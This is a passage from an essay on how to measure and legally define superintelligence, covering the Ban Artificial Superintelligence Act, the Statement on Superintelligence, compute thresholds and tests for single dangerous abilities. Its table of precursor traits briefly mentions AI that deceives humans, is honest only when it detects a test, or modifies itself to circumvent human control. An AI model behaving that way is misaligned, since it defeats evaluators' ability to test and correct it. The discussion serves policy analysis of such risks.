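That calculation assumes that the attempts are independent. If they covered only five kinds of task, and the system either succeeded at every task of a kind or failed at all of them, the evidence would be closer to that from five attempts. The lead would shrink to about 1.4 bits, or odds of less than 3 to 1. A study with a few tasks of each of fifty kinds would therefore be far more convincing than one with hundreds of programming tasks.

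A new measure would improve forecasts only if it predicted better than a simple trend line, which can be hard to do. METR's own trend line forecast its November 2026 time horizon about as well as Ho and colleagues' index of 38 benchmarks did.

The last step is the most relevant to superintelligence, because it shows how quickly the forecasts get worse as systems improve. If they are off by 3 percentage points for slightly stronger systems, by 8 for the next generation and by 20 for the one after that, nobody should trust a forecast for a machine five generations ahead.

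Parts of such a study already exist. The Remote Labor Index includes withheld projects that clients paid for, though human judges decide which ones pass. But no study can include some tasks, such as overpowering humanity. Researchers would have to test harmless substitutes, like authorized break-ins, and then judge how well the results predict performance on the real task.

### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

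Lawmakers are already writing definitions without such evidence. *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI* (Perrigo, 2026) describes bills in the United States and the United Kingdom. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the American bill, the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, in September 2026. It is unlikely to pass Congress, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026). But some violations would carry up to 20 years in prison, so developers would need to know exactly what it forbids.

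The word "superintelligence" doesn't by itself identify which systems are meant. The week Sanders and Casar unveiled their bill to ban superintelligence, President Trump announced that government documents would use "super intelligence" for all AI. Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence* reports both his announcement and the bill sponsors' definition, which covers an AI that either outperforms people mentally in "most domains" or is powerful enough to disempower or destroy humanity, for instance by toppling the federal government.

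The comparison with people is easier to apply than Bostrom's definition, because any lead counts and an ordinal scale is enough. But it leaves open which people are the standard. A model that beats 60% of adults in most subjects is a superintelligence if the standard is the average adult, but falls far short if it is the best person in each field.

Whether an AI outperforms people in "most domains" depends on how the domains are divided. Suppose a list has ten domains and an AI beats people only at translation, so it leads in 10% of them. If each direction of translation between ten languages is instead counted as a separate domain, the list has 99 domains, 90 of them translation, and the AI leads in 91%. CeSIA suggests saying, for instance, that a system outperforms 75% of skilled adults on 30% of cognitive tasks. This makes clear which people count, but the percentage of tasks still depends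 on how the tasks are divided.

*The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a summary by Sanders and Casar from earlier that month, set a lower threshold. An AI had only to "match or exceed" people across "a broad range of domains or tasks", which arguably covered chatbots already on sale. The summary also counted any system that people could easily modify to reach that level, which is sensible because a developer might otherwise escape the ban by leaving out one last round of training.

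The clause about destroying or disempowering humanity names the outcome that the sponsors fear, so it has the same weakness as defining intelligence as power. An examiner can't measure the ability directly, and it depends on a system's surroundings. A mediocre planner might qualify if it controlled a nuclear arsenal, and a brilliant planner on a sealed computer might not qualify until someone connected it to a network.

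### The precursor traits

The bill would also ban any system with a "superintelligence precursor characteristic", which it defines as one that "could lead to" superintelligence. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) explains that the bill lists six such traits and that a single one would make a system illegal to develop or even possess. Taken alone, "could lead to" would require a court to predict the course of AI research. The list makes this unnecessary, but most of its entries are broad. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) mentions weapons design, deception and self-modification, and Reason adds hacking. The tests and examples below are illustrations and don't come from the bill:

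| Trait | A possible test | Might wrongly include | Might miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helping to design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons | See whether people with the AI do better on a harmless substitute task | A good chemistry tutor | A system that helps only experts, if the test used beginners |
| Circumventing restrictions to hack into computers | Let it attack test networks | A tool that security firms use to test their clients' defences | A system that persuades staff to reveal passwords |
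| Deceiving humans | Count how often people believe its false statements | A poker program that bluffs | A system that is honest only when it detects a test |
| Modifying its own functions | Compare its code and settings before and after use | A spam filter that learns from new messages | A system that builds a better successor and leaves itself alone |

The first trait on the bill's list is "the capacity to automate or greatly accelerate" AI research and development. Reason argues that this already covers the leading models, and notes that the bill's sponsors say today's AI can automate research. It also cites a November estimate by METR that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, mostly because of AI's use in research. The bill doesn't specify whether that counts as "greatly" accelerating research, or how much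 research an AI must do to "automate" it. Even a simple program that tunes another program's settings automates some research, and OpenAI's agents completed 46% of research tasks that take a person two to four hours.

Reason is right about the wording, but the bill may cover today's systems deliberately. In the sponsors' press release, reprinted in Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, Casar says the bill would immediately halt AI's capacity "to develop new AI instead of humans". If that is the aim, the trait serves to ban an ability AI already has, and people can argue for or against the ban without deciding whether systems with that ability are close to superintelligence.

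### The Statement on Superintelligence

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on risks from AI, published the Statement on Superintelligence. Its signatories include the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. *Superintelligence ban* quotes the statement's call for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence". The prohibition would last until scientists broadly agreed that developers could build superintelligence safely and keep it under control, and until the public strongly supported building it.

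The statement's preamble describes superintelligence as AI that can significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks. This makes clear which people the AI must outperform, but "significantly" again requires a scale on which the size of a gap is meaningful. The description would also exclude a machine that was far better than any person at virology and hacking but ordinary at everything else.

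Pollsters could measure both conditions for lifting the ban once someone had decided what share of scientists makes a broad consensus. However, scientists would have little basis for agreeing that a superintelligence was controllable unless they could predict what it would be able to do. The statement's vagueness is easier to excuse than the bill's, since people who sign a public appeal only have to agree on a direction and don't risk prison if they misread it.

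### Limits on computing power

A draft bill from the Office of Senator Bernie Sanders (2026) quotes the statement's call, then proposes a moratorium on building AI data centres, which inspectors could enforce without a definition of superintelligence.

Other proposals limit or regulate training compute. The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act would pause work on systems trained with at least 10^25 operations until a new federal department had written safety rules (Stan, 2026, *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*). A draft treaty that MIRI researchers published in November 2025 sets its limit at 10^24. Senator Josh Hawley's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (U.S. Senate, 2025) would set up a federal testing programme for systems above 10^26.

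A bill in the U.S. Congress is based on hardware capacity instead, and covers data centres that can perform at least 10^20 operations a second. At full capacity, such a centre would reach the treaty's limit in under three hours, 10^25 operations in about 28 hours, and Hawley's threshold in less than 12 days.

Training compute is excellent as a measurement. It is on a ratio scale, two people calculating it honestly would get nearly the same figure, and a developer can calculate it before training starts. But it measures what went into a system, and the relation between that and what the system can do keeps changing. Suppose better methods cut the operations needed for a given ability to a third each year. After four years, a system trained with 10^25 operations could do what would have taken about 8 × 10^26 at the start. Systems under a fixed compute threshold could therefore become more capable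 every year.

A threshold on training compute would also cover some harmless systems, such as a very large weather model, and miss dangerous ones that get their abilities by other means. The 10,000 agents that OpenAI ran for 88 hours on the Navier–Stokes problem used a great deal of computation that no limit on training would count. Under Hawley's bill, the Energy Secretary could replace the 10^26 threshold by rule if Congress approved, according to Congress Docket.

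Hawley's bill has a separate definition of superintelligence. LegisLetter's *S. 2938* summarizes it as a system that can operate autonomously for long periods, match or exceed human cognition in most domains, and potentially modify itself to circumvent human control. METR's time horizon would help measure the first ability. But if a system needs all three to qualify, the definition would miss a machine that outperformed everyone at everything and never modified itself.

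### A threshold for one dangerous ability

In an interview that Reason quotes, Casar suggested a "skinny bill" against recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that repeatedly designs better AI. CeSIA argues more generally that regulators should test for dangerous abilities and leave "intelligence" out of it, because it doesn't matter whether those abilities come from real understanding or clever pattern matching. The textbook quotes the AI safety researcher Victoria Krakovna, who gives the same advice partly because people dismiss the risks by saying that intelligence is ill-defined.

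For example, a test could measure how much an AI helps people make weapons. Suppose 100 biology graduates attempt a harmless task that requires the same skills as making a dangerous virus. Half of them, chosen at random, can use the AI. If 30% of those with the AI succeed and 10% of the others do, the AI has raised the success rate by 20 percentage points, with a 95% margin of error of about 15 points either way. A law could set a limit of, say, 10 points and specify the time allowed, the participants' training and the number of people needed for a firm result. The test doesn't require comparing the AI with a mouse or choosing a reference machine, and its result is fairly direct evidence of the danger.

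Self-improvement is harder to test this way. Measuring how much AI speeds up research requires estimating how fast the research would have gone without it, which is the problem of the default distribution again. A company could withhold AI from randomly chosen projects and compare the results, but it would have little incentive to do so while racing its competitors. A skinny bill would also need to define "recursive self-improvement", a term that Reason found only once in the larger bill, without an explanation.

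Separate thresholds can fail when a system combines abilities. Suppose stealing a company's secrets requires finding a flaw in its software, tricking an employee and then avoiding detection, and the law bans systems that succeed at any of these steps more than 90% of the time. If the steps are independent, a system that succeeds at each one half the time completes the theft in about one attempt in eight. At 80% per step, it completes the theft in more than half of its attempts and is still legal. Regulators could add a test of the whole theft, but they would have to anticipate it first.

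A law against known dangers could rely mostly on thresholds of this kind, without any general measure. But they can't cover a danger nobody has listed, and they don't help predict whether a system could cure ageing. A general score might still be useful as a trigger. If it rose much faster than expected, regulators could repeat the expensive tests early and look for abilities that weren't on the list, even if they couldn't tell from the score which ones they would find.
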